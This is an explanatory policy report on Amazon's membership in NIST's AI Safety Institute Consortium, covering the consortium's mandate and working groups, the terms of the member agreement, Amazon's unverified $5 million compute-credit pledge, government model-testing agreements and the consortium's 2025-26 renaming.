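# Amazon's membership in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium at NIST

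## What the consortium was set up to do

The AI Safety Institute Consortium is a group of companies, universities, civil society organisations and state and local governments that works with the US government on ways of measuring how safe artificial intelligence is. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, founded and runs it. More than 200 organisations, including Amazon, belonged at its launch in February 2024. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium.

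NIST develops reliable ways to measure things and helps industries settle on standards, in fields as varied as electronic health records, computer chips and atomic clocks, according to a description quoted in AgencyIQ's *What life sciences companies need to know about NIST’s new AI guidance*. It had roughly 3,400 employees in early 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. It does not license AI products or fine the companies that make them. Its best-known work on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023, is a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI systems.

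### The institute and the consortium

The US AI Safety Institute was a government office inside NIST, with its own leaders and staff, whose job was to test and study advanced AI. The consortium consists of outside organisations that have signed an agreement to work with NIST. Despite the similar names, a company in the consortium has not joined a government body, and its membership does not mean that the institute has tested its models.

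NIST's *A USAISI Workshop*, the slides for a November 2023 workshop, lists the consortium as one of the US AI Safety Institute's three "pillars". The other two are research and "implementation", which means building test methods and running evaluations. Testing for national security went to a separate body, the TRAINS Taskforce, which the institute chaired. NIST listed only federal bodies as its initial members: the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

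News about the institute therefore often doesn't apply to the consortium. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 2026 published by ABC News, reported that the government office had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

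### From executive order to launch

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (2023), on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. It gave NIST a stack of assignments. NIST (2023) summarised them in its call for members:

- a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound
- guidance on authenticating human-made content and watermarking AI-made content
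- guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do
- environments in which to test them

NIST added that it would "rely heavily" on industry and other outside parties to carry them out, which is the clearest reason the consortium exists.

The US government announced the institute on 1 November, at the UK's AI Safety Summit. A day later NIST published the consortium's founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Any interested organisation could send a letter describing its intended role, its expertise and the products, data or services it would contribute. NIST would select participants from the complete letters, first come, first served, and each would sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research with a federal agency. NIST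 had received more than 600 letters by 15 January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023).

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium on 8 February 2024. NIST described it as the largest collection of test and evaluation teams yet established. The first member list (NIST, 2024) included "Amazon.com" along with the software company Alteryx, American University's business school, Anthropic, Apple and Bank of America. This mix is consistent with NIST's published selection procedure, which did not consider how safe an applicant's own AI was, so membership should not be read as a mark of quality.

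### What "a new measurement science" means

NIST wrote in the founding notice that the consortium would help establish "a new measurement science" for AI. At the launch, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, explained this goal by saying that with any new technology, "we need to know how to measure its capabilities, its limitations, its impacts" (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Press Briefing*).

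An older NIST consortium, Genome in a Bottle, helps show what this involves. It provides human genomes that NIST and its partners have carefully characterised. A laboratory can sequence the same DNA and compare its results with the reference to find out how often its equipment errs. Laboratories that have done this can trust each other's results. AI had very few such references in 2023. A developer could report that its model was safe based on tests it had chosen, run and scored itself, and there was no agreed standard for checking the result.

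One of the missing measurements was "uplift", which is how much access to an AI system increases what a person can do. It matters most for dangerous work, such as making a biological weapon. In a basic experiment, if 30 out of 100 people complete a task with a model's help and 20 out of another 100 complete it without the model, the uplift is ten percentage points.

The uplift figure depends on how the experiment is set up. It may shrink if the second group can use a search engine, and it may change again if the participants are trained biologists rather than novices. Because running the experiment on a real weapon would be unethical, participants must do a harmless substitute task, and someone must decide how well success at that task predicts success with a real weapon. Two companies that make these choices differently can both report low uplift and mean different things by it.

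This gap is still open. On 24 November 2026, three years after the founding notice, the institute asked for public comment by 22 February 2027 on a first draft of guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

### The nine tasks

In the notice, NIST made the consortium responsible for "an array of efforts", of which it listed nine:

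1. Guidelines, tools and best practices that could feed into industry standards for developing and deploying AI safely.
2. Guidance and benchmarks for identifying what AI systems can do, especially what could cause harm.
3. Secure ways of developing generative AI, with special attention to "dual-use" foundation models, large general-purpose models that could serve harmful ends as well as useful ones.
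4. Testing environments, and making sure that people can get access to them.
5. Methods and skills for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, and for machine learning that protects the privacy of the people in the data.
6. Guidance and tools for authenticating digital content.
7. Criteria for the skills that people who work with AI need, such as managing risks and testing systems.
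8. Research on how people make sense of AI and deal with it in different settings.
9. Guidance on how the parties that build, supply and use an AI system depend on one another over its lifetime.

The list is broad and slightly repetitive, with testing environments appearing under both the third and fourth tasks. Nearly everything on it would result in a document, a method or a tool. In the notice, NIST set no deadlines or criteria for completing a task, and it gave the consortium no power to approve a model or hold one back. The consortium is therefore hard to judge by its mandate, and any assessment depends largely on its visible output.

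### The five working groups

At the November 2023 workshop, NIST initially planned four working groups: generative AI, synthetic content, evaluating AI capabilities, and society and technology. It ended up with five, having dropped society and technology, separated red-teaming from capability evaluation, and given safety and security its own group. Members could apparently join as many as they liked. LF AI & Data, an open-source software foundation, reported that people from its generative AI community had joined all five. Each group's intended output follows from the executive order's assignments and the nine tasks.

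The group on generative AI risk management was meant to make the AI RMF usable for generative systems. The framework is general, but a company that runs a chatbot needs to know which risks are specific to chatbots and what to do and record about each.

Synthetic content means images, sound, video and text that AI has made or altered. NIST's slides list authentication, detection, labelling and deepfakes under this heading. A provenance record travels with a file and shows where it came from. A watermark is a signal inside the content that software can pick up. Detection tools work without either by looking for traces that the generating model left behind. The group was to work towards guidance and tools for telling real content from artificial.

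The work on capability evaluations was the closest to NIST's usual kind of measurement. The consortium planned to produce test environments, benchmarks and guidance for establishing what a model can do, especially its harmful abilities. The slides cover testing before a model's release and monitoring afterwards.

Red-teaming needs different guidance from benchmarking because a benchmark uses the same questions for every model, while a red team changes its attack as it learns where a particular model is weak. This finds problems a fixed test would miss, but the result depends heavily on who did the attacking and how long they had. The red-teaming group was to develop methods and practices to make these exercises more dependable.

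The safety and security group took on the third task, secure development. It was to produce guidance on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of models, especially dual-use foundation models.

Three of the nine tasks don't clearly belong to any of these groups: workforce skills, the study of how people deal with AI, and the dependencies between builders, suppliers and users. The groups may have touched on them, but most of the subjects that got their own group were ones on which the executive order had assigned NIST a deliverable.

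### What the consortium had produced by December 2024

The consortium had more than 290 members by the time they first met in person, on 7 December 2024 at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, published a few days later, is the main public account of the consortium's first year. It describes three pieces of work that members presented.

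One was a voluntary template for organisations to share data and analysis about how they manage the risks of generative AI. It was meant to accompany NIST's own guidance on the subject. If many companies used it, outsiders could compare them more easily than when each company writes its safety report in its own way. Members presented "key findings" about this approach, but NIST did not give them in its summary or say whether any company had used the template.

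Consortium members also looked for better ways to test whether foundation models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and drew lessons about assessing capabilities, modelling threats and designing evaluations. In practice, threat modelling comes first, because testers need to decide who the attacker is and which step that attacker would find hard before they can usefully test whether a model helps with it.

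The third was about safeguards, the measures that stop people from deliberately misusing a model. Members had assessed the difficulties and next steps for models "deployed as a service", which users reach over the internet while the company keeps the model on its own computers. This lets the company filter requests and cut off users, which it can no longer do once it releases the model for download.

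NIST described the year's results as findings, lessons and next steps. That is respectable for about ten months of work by volunteers from hundreds of organisations, but it falls well short of the benchmarks and testing environments in the founding notice.

NIST's publications on the same subjects from this period are poor evidence of what the consortium did, because NIST issued them in its own name and under its own instructions from the president. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, the companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, came out in July 2024 and lists eight individual authors (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues). NIST (2024) also listed, as part of its work under the executive order, a guide to secure software development for generative AI and the institute's draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. Consortium members may well have influenced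 these texts, as others could through public comment. The reporting template is better evidence of the consortium's work, though it too was a supplement to a NIST document.

### How open the work was

"The work of the consortium will be open and transparent," NIST wrote in the founding notice, and it repeated the promise in its answers to prospective members. The workshop slides limited this to an open and transparent approach "where possible". In May 2026, *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, an article on the trade news site FedScoop, said it was "unclear what the organization has been doing" and reported that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

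This claim is too strong as worded. The consortium's goals had been in the Federal Register since 2023. NIST had also published the plenary summary, which gave the date, place and topics, so at least one meeting and some claimed accomplishments were on record.

FedScoop also omitted a more substantial public document, NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published in August 2025. It came out of a January 2025 workshop at which about 140 experts discussed AI agents, systems that use software tools to take actions as well as produce text. The participants proposed seven ways of classifying those tools, for instance by what they do, how much harm they could cause or how easily someone can monitor them. The document includes two detailed classifications that a developer could use. One sorts tools by whether they help a model perceive, reason or act. The other combines what an agent may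 change with whether its surroundings can be trusted, so an agent that only reads the open web is classified separately from one that operates a whole computer.

Still, FedScoop was right about most of what an outsider would want to know. The plenary summary is a few paragraphs long and contains no minutes, presentations or list of participants. It names three topics but not what members concluded about them. There can be good reasons to withhold details, particularly in the chemical and biological work, where a detailed account of what models can do might help people who intend harm. Those reasons hardly apply to a blank reporting form. NIST may have meant openness among the members more than openness to the public, but the notice does not make that distinction. By July 2026, the amended agreement limited members' public statements about the consortium to a set text, according to NIST's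 *AI Consortium FAQs*.

Neither the plenary summary nor the account of the agents workshop credits any work to a particular member. About 140 experts spent part of January 2025 on the tools of AI agents, but neither document shows whether any of them came from Amazon.

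## What a member signs and owes

A member of the consortium must pay NIST $1,000 a year, contribute expertise and make a reasonable effort to take part. These terms are in a standard cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), for which NIST issued a reference template in December 2023. Amazon's signed copy does not appear to be public and could differ from the template in places, so the template is the best available guide to what the company agreed to.

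### The letter of interest

The letter had to describe the organisation's role, its expertise and what it would contribute. In the founding notice, NIST said it wanted technical expertise in at least one of 17 areas, ranging from red-teaming and fairness to economic analysis and psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities and traits. Members could also bring models, data or products, support the infrastructure for shared projects, or host researchers and workshops. A cloud computing company could plausibly offer something in each of these categories, but a small charity could also qualify by offering one person who knew a lot about one subject.

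NIST told applicants to leave proprietary information out of their letters and said it would not treat anything in them as proprietary, so Amazon's letter shouldn't contain trade secrets. The letter would be the simplest evidence of what the company offered to do.

The web form that NIST was using in October 2026 asks for the same three things. NIST estimates that the form takes about five minutes to complete, including time to gather the information.

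### Selection and signing

NIST originally planned to accept letters on an ongoing basis, but it stopped after the first round, in January 2024. It was still turning new applicants away when it updated its answers to prospective members in June 2025. Amazon was on the first member list in February 2024, so it presumably applied during the roughly ten weeks between the founding notice and the January cut-off.

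Although NIST took complete letters first come, first served, only about half of the 600 or so had led to a membership by the end of the year. The figures don't show how many applicants NIST declined and how many lost interest once they saw the contract.

The next step was to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST. Under a CRADA, federal law lets government laboratories share staff, equipment and facilities with an outside partner but not pay that partner, so any money goes from the member to NIST. Organisations that could not legally sign a CRADA could join under a different agreement, at NIST's discretion.

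NIST marked five organisations on its first list as "provisional" members, including Stability AI and Thomson Reuters, but did not explain the label. They may not have finished signing. Amazon's entry has no such mark, which is consistent with Amazon having signed an agreement by early February 2024 but doesn't prove it.

In July 2026 NIST told members that they must name in their CRADA every individual who takes part, including people who help informally or for a short time. Each organisation also has a principal investigator, who leads its side of the research. The public accounts of the consortium's meetings don't show whether anyone from Amazon was assigned to the work, or who they were, but Amazon's CRADA does if it follows the naming rule.

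Members then chose among the five working groups, but NIST made the final decision. This could help NIST stop one industry from filling a group. It also meant that a company could not be sure of a place in the group whose guidance would affect its business most.

### The fee and the work

Suppose a member signed in February 2024 and its agreement runs to 15 January 2029. If the $1,000 fee is due on signing and again each February, the member makes five payments, the last in February 2028, for a total of $5,000. If the later payments are due every 15 January instead, a sixth falls on the agreement's last day and the total is $6,000. On either schedule, the payments due by December 2026 come to $3,000.

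The $1,000 annual fee is a token amount for Amazon, and members' fees can't fund much research at NIST. Three hundred members paying it would bring in $300,000 a year, which might cover a few salaries. The consortium's main resource is the time of its members' experts.

For that reason, under the template each member must also make an intellectual contribution and is expected to work in at least one working group. The contribution could be a test method, comments on a draft or an engineer's account of how a safeguard fails in practice. Contributions vary widely in value. A company that lends three specialists for a year and one that sends a single person to comment on drafts could both reasonably say they had contributed.

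The template's standard for this work is "reasonable efforts", which in a contract generally means trying in good faith without promising a result. What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. Amazon should arguably do more than a small charity because it has more AI engineers, but it could reply that it has many other demands on them. NIST would have trouble proving a breach unless a member did nothing.

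### Who controls the results

Members must hold back findings from the consortium's work until NIST has published the collective results. Inventions go into the public domain, but proprietary information that a member brings to the work stays protected. NIST returns any unspent contributions.

Suppose an Amazon engineer and a university researcher in a working group develop a better way to score red-teaming exercises and test it on confidential records of attacks on an Amazon product. Amazon can keep the records confidential, but it can't patent the scoring method, and a competitor can use the method for free. Neither the engineer nor the researcher can publish the findings until NIST releases the group's results, even if that takes a year.

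The rule on inventions makes sense for a body that wants to create common measurements, because a test is much less useful as a standard if one company owns it and can charge its rivals to use it. Members make a concession by accepting the rule, since the law on CRADAs ordinarily gives the outside partner the option of an exclusive licence to inventions that government staff help to make. The drawback is that a company has a reason to keep its most valuable ideas out of the consortium and develop them on its own, so that it can patent them or keep them secret.

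Holding back findings stops a member from announcing the favourable half of a joint study before the rest is ready, and gives NIST a chance to catch errors. But it also lets NIST decide when findings are published. If NIST publishes little, as it did in the consortium's first year, members that have done substantial work may be unable to show it. A lack of published work is therefore weak evidence that a particular member did nothing, and a member's own account of its contribution is hard to check.

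### What membership leaves out

NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium agreement, so Amazon could belong for the full five years without NIST ever testing one of its AI models. A member may offer a model for a shared project, since models were among the contributions NIST invited, but the project would use it to develop a test method rather than to produce a government verdict on the model.

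Clause 4.6 of the template also requires the government to have a separate agreement with the developer if it wants to test a specific model for national security risks.

On 29 August 2024, NIST announced that the institute had signed its first two agreements of this kind, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both had been on the consortium's first member list six months earlier. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding would give the institute access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also work together on research into how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

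Testers who see a model before its release can report a dangerous ability while the developer can still fix the problem or delay the launch. After the release, millions of people may already be using the model. But NIST did not describe any power to block a release, so the companies remained free to ignore the institute's advice.

Later agreements give a better idea of what this testing involves. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI, the government office that signed them, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators want these versions because a model that refuses to answer a question about weapons may still be able to answer it, and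 a determined user may get around the refusal. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

None of this is part of consortium membership. Google and Microsoft were on the first member list more than two years before NIST announced these agreements, and xAI was not on that list. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the testing partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda. NIST did not name Amazon in either the 2024 or the 2026 announcement. Amazon could have an agreement that NIST has not announced, but its consortium membership is not evidence of one.

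A memorandum of understanding is usually less formal than a CRADA, and often neither side can enforce it in court. But an AI company agrees to much more in these memoranda than in the consortium contract. To find out whether the government has examined a company's models, a reader can look for a testing agreement and, better still, published results.

### Leaving and changing the terms

Either NIST or the member can end a membership on 30 days' notice, so Amazon's could end before the agreement expires in January 2029.

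NIST has more control over changes to the agreement. It may propose new terms to all members and terminate the agreements of those that do not sign. A member can argue against an amendment, but if NIST insists, the member must accept it or leave. Without this power, NIST would have to negotiate separately with each of the hundreds of members on the standard contract, or let a single member block a change.

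NIST used this arrangement when it renamed the consortium and widened its scope in May 2026. NIST said existing members did not have to apply again but had to sign an amendment. A company that joined a consortium for AI safety in 2024 could therefore have to decide whether to stay after the consortium's priorities changed.

### How much this binds a large company

The contract puts very little pressure on a company of Amazon's size to contribute. The fee is negligible, the "reasonable efforts" standard is easy to meet, and the company can leave in a month. If a member loses interest, NIST's most obvious response is to end its membership, which may not trouble a company that has already stopped taking part.

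The restrictions on results could burden Amazon more. Giving up a patent on a useful testing method might matter commercially, and waiting for NIST could delay a research paper. But Amazon has a good deal of control over its exposure, since it decides which ideas and people to bring. It could join a working group, follow the discussion, comment on drafts and keep its more valuable research in-house, and under the template, NIST would have little ground for complaint.

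The terms are undemanding for good reasons. The first member list included the New York Public Library and Queer in AI as well as Amazon and Google, and a contract that required a team of engineers or access to a frontier model would have excluded most of the smaller groups. NIST also could not make companies join. Low demands helped it bring a wide range of people into the discussion, which is useful for writing guidance that many different organisations will have to apply.

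NIST could have kept the entry requirements low and still asked more of its largest members. For instance, it could have required each AI developer to state publicly which groups it had joined and how many people it had assigned. This would have revealed no trade secrets and taken Amazon almost no effort, and it would have let outsiders distinguish companies that were doing the work from those that had only signed the form.

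## What Amazon promised and what can be checked

When Amazon announced in February 2024 that it had joined the consortium, it also promised the AI Safety Institute $5 million in compute credits, which cover use of Amazon's cloud computers. The membership contract did not require a contribution that large. Nearly three years later, there appears to be no public account of whether the institute received the credits or how it used them.

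### The announcement

Much of the announcement is standard wording that confirms Amazon had joined but doesn't describe what it planned to do. Amazon wrote that it was helping to establish a new measurement science, which would identify "proven, scalable, and interoperable measurements and methodologies". It added that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse them. Clause 7.5 of the standard agreement gave every member this wording, and the version NIST issued in 2026 opens with a blank for the member's name.

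Amazon itself added the credits and two subjects in which it was "especially interested": how to evaluate very large models, and how to improve pre-release testing by focusing on the risks of particular domains.

Amazon intended the credits to help develop tools that organisations could use to check the safety of their foundation models. Amazon has a commercial reason to want such tools. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers customers a choice of models through its Bedrock service, and a bank or hospital is more likely to use a model if there is an accepted way to test it. Amazon also wrote that it wanted to help inform international standards "in the interest of our customers".

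### The two interests

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The largest language models of early 2024 had hundreds of billions of them, which made these models expensive to test. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A leading AI chip of the time had about 80 gigabytes of memory, so a tester would need at least 13 chips just to load the model. For a thorough evaluation, the tester might then ask the model thousands of questions, several times each because the answers vary, and start again whenever the developer changed the model.

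The methods may have to change too. If a test designed for small models is too easy for large ones, the large models all score near the top and testers can't tell them apart. Large general-purpose models can also do so many things that testers can't list them all in advance, so testers need ways to search for abilities they did not expect. Parameter count is only a rough guide to which models need these methods, since a newer small model can be more capable than an older large one.

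This interest fits well with the offer of credits. The institute could use Amazon's chips to run any model whose files it had. The credits would help less with a model that stayed on its developer's computers, because most of the computing would happen there.

Domain-specific risks are the dangers a model poses in a particular field. Amazon did not name any fields in the announcement, and the phrase could cover weapons as well as medicine, where the danger might be a wrong dose. Tests in either field need specialists. A general benchmark may include some chemistry questions, but it takes a chemist to judge whether an answer would get someone past a real obstacle to making a weapon.

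Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers a standard set of questions about how AI companies manage risk. It lists three domains on which Amazon focuses when testing its own models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and the automation of AI research. Although the consortium had worked on chemical and biological risks in 2024, there is no public evidence that its work shaped Amazon's tests or vice versa, and other leading developers chose similar domains.

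### What the credits were worth

Five million dollars is 5,000 times the annual membership fee. Fees from 300 members would take nearly 17 years to raise as much.

The pledge was also large compared with the institute's public funding. In January 2024, four senators asked for $10 million to establish the institute, according to Senator Todd Young's *Young Leads Effort to Ensure U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation* (2024). That year's spending bill included "up to" that amount, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First Of Its Kind Funding*. On paper, Amazon had offered at least half as much as Congress was providing to set up the institute.

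That comparison overstates the credits' value, because the institute could use public money to hire people, while the credits could only buy computing from Amazon. If a server with eight top-end AI chips rented for $50 an hour, the credits would pay for 100,000 hours, enough to run 11 such servers continuously for a year. That would be a substantial resource for testing models, but of little use to an office without enough engineers to design and run the tests.

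Credits also cost the giver less than cash, because their face value is normally based on the customer price, which includes the seller's profit and a share of its fixed costs. If the machines would otherwise stand idle, the extra cost is mostly electricity and wear. The cost approaches the full price when paying customers are waiting for the same machines, because Amazon loses a sale. AI chips were in short supply in early 2024, so credits used on them may have cost Amazon closer to the full price.

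Unused credits cost Amazon almost nothing. If it cost Amazon 60 cents to provide a dollar's worth of computing, and the institute used half of its credits, the $5 million pledge would cost Amazon $1.5 million. The 60-cent cost and the 50% usage rate are only illustrative, as Amazon does not appear to have published the real figures.

Giving credits can also bring in business, because people who build their tools on one company's cloud may keep paying for it after the credits run out to avoid the work of moving. AWS has considered this in at least one other programme, a $50 million offer of credits, training and expertise to public sector organisations. When AWS launched it in June 2024, it listed "evidence of future solution adoption" among the factors for deciding who would get credits. AWS may have had no such motive in the institute's case, but a government testing office would be a useful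 customer.

The pledge was modest compared with a later Amazon commitment. In February 2026, AWS announced up to $100 million in credits over three years for US national security and scientific work, 20 times what Amazon had promised for AI safety testing.

### Whether the credits arrived

Amazon has described the pledge publicly at least four times, including in an AWS post about the National Security Memorandum on AI, which the White House released on 24 October 2024.

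| Date | Document | Amazon's description | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Amazon's announcement | "will also contribute $5 million in compute credits" | The institute |
| June 2024 | AWS post on its public sector programme | "is contributing $5 million" | Not stated |
| After 24 October 2024 | AWS post on the memorandum | "$5 million commitment in compute credits" | The consortium |
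| October 2025 | Amazon's G7 report | "committed $5 million in compute credits" | The consortium |

In its June 2024 description, AWS came closest to claiming that the contribution had been delivered, but "is contributing" could mean a transfer under way or a promise Amazon still intended to keep. AWS also left out that the contribution was in credits, so a reader could easily take it for cash. By October 2025, 20 months after the announcement, Amazon was again describing a commitment, which would be accurate even if the institute had received nothing.

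The change of recipient may be careless wording. Amazon failed to distinguish clearly between the two bodies from the start, referring in its announcement to its "involvement in this Institute" when it had joined only the consortium. But the difference could affect what happened to the credits. Under the standard consortium agreement, NIST returns unspent contributions to the member, so if Amazon provided the credits under that agreement, some may have gone back. If it gave them to the institute separately, other terms may apply.

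Amazon has given much more detail about other projects. In the same answer of its G7 report, it described a $20 million programme on fairness in AI, funded jointly with the National Science Foundation, and reported that the programme had supported 70 faculty members at more than 40 institutions and led to 283 publications. For the NIST credits, it gave only the amount and purpose. AWS also wrote, in a published progress report on its public sector programme, that an organisation called Noblis had cut the time for some tasks from over five hours to as little as seconds.

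Amazon is willing to publicise results when it has them, so its silence is weak evidence that the credits had produced little to advertise by late 2025. The institute may have used them for sensitive tests it did not want to discuss, or Amazon may have left the reporting to NIST. A freedom of information request to NIST for Amazon's agreement, and for any record of credits accepted, used or returned, might settle the matter.

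The answer also matters to the public because in August 2024 the institute agreed to test models from Anthropic, which AWS describes as a strategic partner. If the institute ran any of those tests on computing that Amazon had donated, it would have had a conflict of interest, which it should have disclosed even if the results were unaffected.

### Working groups, staff and published work

In its announcement, Amazon did not name a working group or any employee who would take part. The group on capability evaluations would have suited both of its stated interests, but no public document appears to show Amazon in that group or any other. No consortium contribution seems to have been published under Amazon's name.

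Some other members were more open about their plans. LF AI & Data reported that its people had joined all five groups, and the chipmaker NVIDIA listed tools and computing resources that it would bring. Neither statement proves that any work was done, and Amazon was unusually exact about the dollar value of its offer. Still, the two statements suggest that a member could describe its role in some detail in 2024, so the agreement probably does not explain why Amazon said so little.

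The rules are now tighter. In July 2026 NIST warned members that it would "take appropriate action" if they went beyond the set text. Members may repost NIST's announcements but must send NIST a draft of any outside article for review. Amazon's silence since then is therefore much less informative than its earlier silence.

Amazon continued to mention the consortium while it was freer to discuss it. In the post on the National Security Memorandum, AWS wrote that through the collaboration it was "helping to advance rigorous evaluation of AI systems" before deployment. AWS repeated the two interests from the original announcement almost word for word and gave no example of work done.

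The post was also sales material. One of its two authors led AWS's worldwide public sector sales of data and AI services, and they argued that AWS was "uniquely positioned" to serve defence and national security customers. Neither this post nor AWS's June post repeated the caveat that NIST endorses no product. A buyer who did not know how the consortium worked could have mistaken membership for a form of approval.

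Amazon was vaguer in its G7 report. It described forums run by agencies such as NIST as a chance to share findings and adopt recommendations from other leading companies. This is a plausible benefit of membership, but Amazon gave no example of a practice it had adopted, though even one would have been good evidence. Amazon Science's *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier’s safety* refers only generally to forums organised by government agencies such as NIST.

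### Whether the government tests Amazon's models

In the G7 report, Amazon listed CAISI separately from the consortium among the organisations it engages with on safety and risk. The list also includes Thorn, a child-protection charity, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Engagement could mean anything from attending a meeting to handing over an unreleased model, so the listing does not show that Amazon has a testing agreement.

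NIST's own pages suggest that Amazon has no testing agreement with the agency. The company is not among the five developers with which NIST has announced such agreements. In early December 2026, NIST's list of news from the government office still showed none with Amazon, though it included a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration on evaluating AI that the government buys. Since NIST publicised those, it would probably have announced a testing agreement with Amazon.

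This reasoning is weaker for the second half of 2026. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the office's staff were informally reporting to the White House. Amazon could have made an arrangement that did not appear on NIST's news page.

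Amazon did not sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a one-page list of safety controls with no penalties or timeline, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where executives agreed to it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft did not sign either, yet Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI. Amazon's absence from the accord therefore does not show whether the government tests its models.

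Outside organizations have tested at least one Amazon model, Nova Premier. Amazon reported using Nemesys Insights to assess risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and METR to assess the automation of AI research. METR also belongs to the consortium, but Amazon arranged these tests itself. AWS scheduled Nova Premier for retirement in September 2026, and Amazon was shifting resources to a new frontier model, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026).

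## How the consortium changed after 2024

The consortium has a different name and different priorities from the one Amazon joined in 2024. The Trump administration took the word "safety" out of the institute's name in June 2025 and out of the consortium's almost a year later. In between, the government office was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), while the outside group was officially still the AI Safety Institute Consortium. The main changes came in this order:

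- **20 January 2025:** President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had given NIST its AI assignments.
- **March 2025:** NIST sent consortium members an amended agreement.
- **June 2025:** The institute became CAISI.
- **23 July 2025:** The White House released its AI Action Plan, which included a recommendation on the consortium.
- **29 May 2026:** NIST renamed the consortium and announced six task groups.

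The revocation removed many of the consortium's original assignments but did not cancel its members' contracts with NIST. NIST had to amend those contracts to change what members had agreed to.

### The March 2025 amendment

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". NIST sent out the amended agreement in early March. The technology magazine Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and had told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness" (summarised in Smith, 2025, *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*). Wired also reported that the amendment dropped work on authenticating content and tracing its origin, which had been a large part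 of the synthetic content group's job.

Accounts differ on how far the change went. According to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, NIST told scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. Smith described a narrower change that affected the list of skills. By Smith's account, an Amazon researcher could still bring a fairness test to a working group, but NIST was no longer asking for one. Neither account shows that NIST banned work on these subjects.

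NIST's current call for members is consistent with the narrower account. The founding notice listed 17 areas of expertise, and the web page that NIST updated in October 2026 lists 11. NIST removed safety, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming and trustworthy AI, and added security vulnerabilities. Explainability, governance and test methods remain, so much of what people usually call AI safety research would still qualify under another heading.

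The administration argued that Biden-era policies had held back innovation and pushed social agendas into AI development, and that removing those policies would make the US more competitive and more secure. The National (2026) later discussed the consortium's renaming alongside a Republican promise of AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". The March amendment also uses the phrase "human flourishing".

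Smith, who directs a responsible AI programme at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that bias is a measurable fault in a product. She and her colleagues had tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. Its answers to the other varieties were 9% worse for comprehension and 25% worse for demeaning content than its answers to standard American and British English. A customer service chatbot with this fault would work less well for some users, whatever their politics. Jason Corso, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan quoted by Biometric Update, compared the administration's approach to a Trojan horse because it promised American leadership while dismantling federal responsibility and funding.

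Smith's argument is stronger on measurement. A tester can give a model the same question in two dialects and compare the answers. Testing for "ideological bias" is also possible, but the tester must first decide what a neutral answer would be, and people with different politics will disagree about that. NIST, whose job is to develop reliable measurements, had removed a term that has established tests and added one that is harder to define.

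The practical effect on the consortium is uncertain. The best-documented work published after the amendment, the August 2025 paper on AI agents' tools, came from a workshop held before the amendment.

### The institute becomes CAISI

The institute's future was in doubt for much of early 2025. It had lost its director, and the administration had left its staff out of the US delegation to an AI summit in Paris. Biometric Update reported that NIST was preparing to lay off 497 people, which would have been about one in seven of its employees. But at his confirmation hearing, the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, Fortune reported.

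In the end the administration kept the office and gave it a new mission. According to slides NIST presented in March 2026 (NIST, 2026), CAISI's aims include spreading the use of AI through the US economy, supporting the adoption of American AI abroad and tracking competition with China. CAISI was also still testing models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and leading the TRAINS Taskforce. Its testing had therefore changed less than its new name suggests, though its reasons for testing had shifted towards national security and competition.

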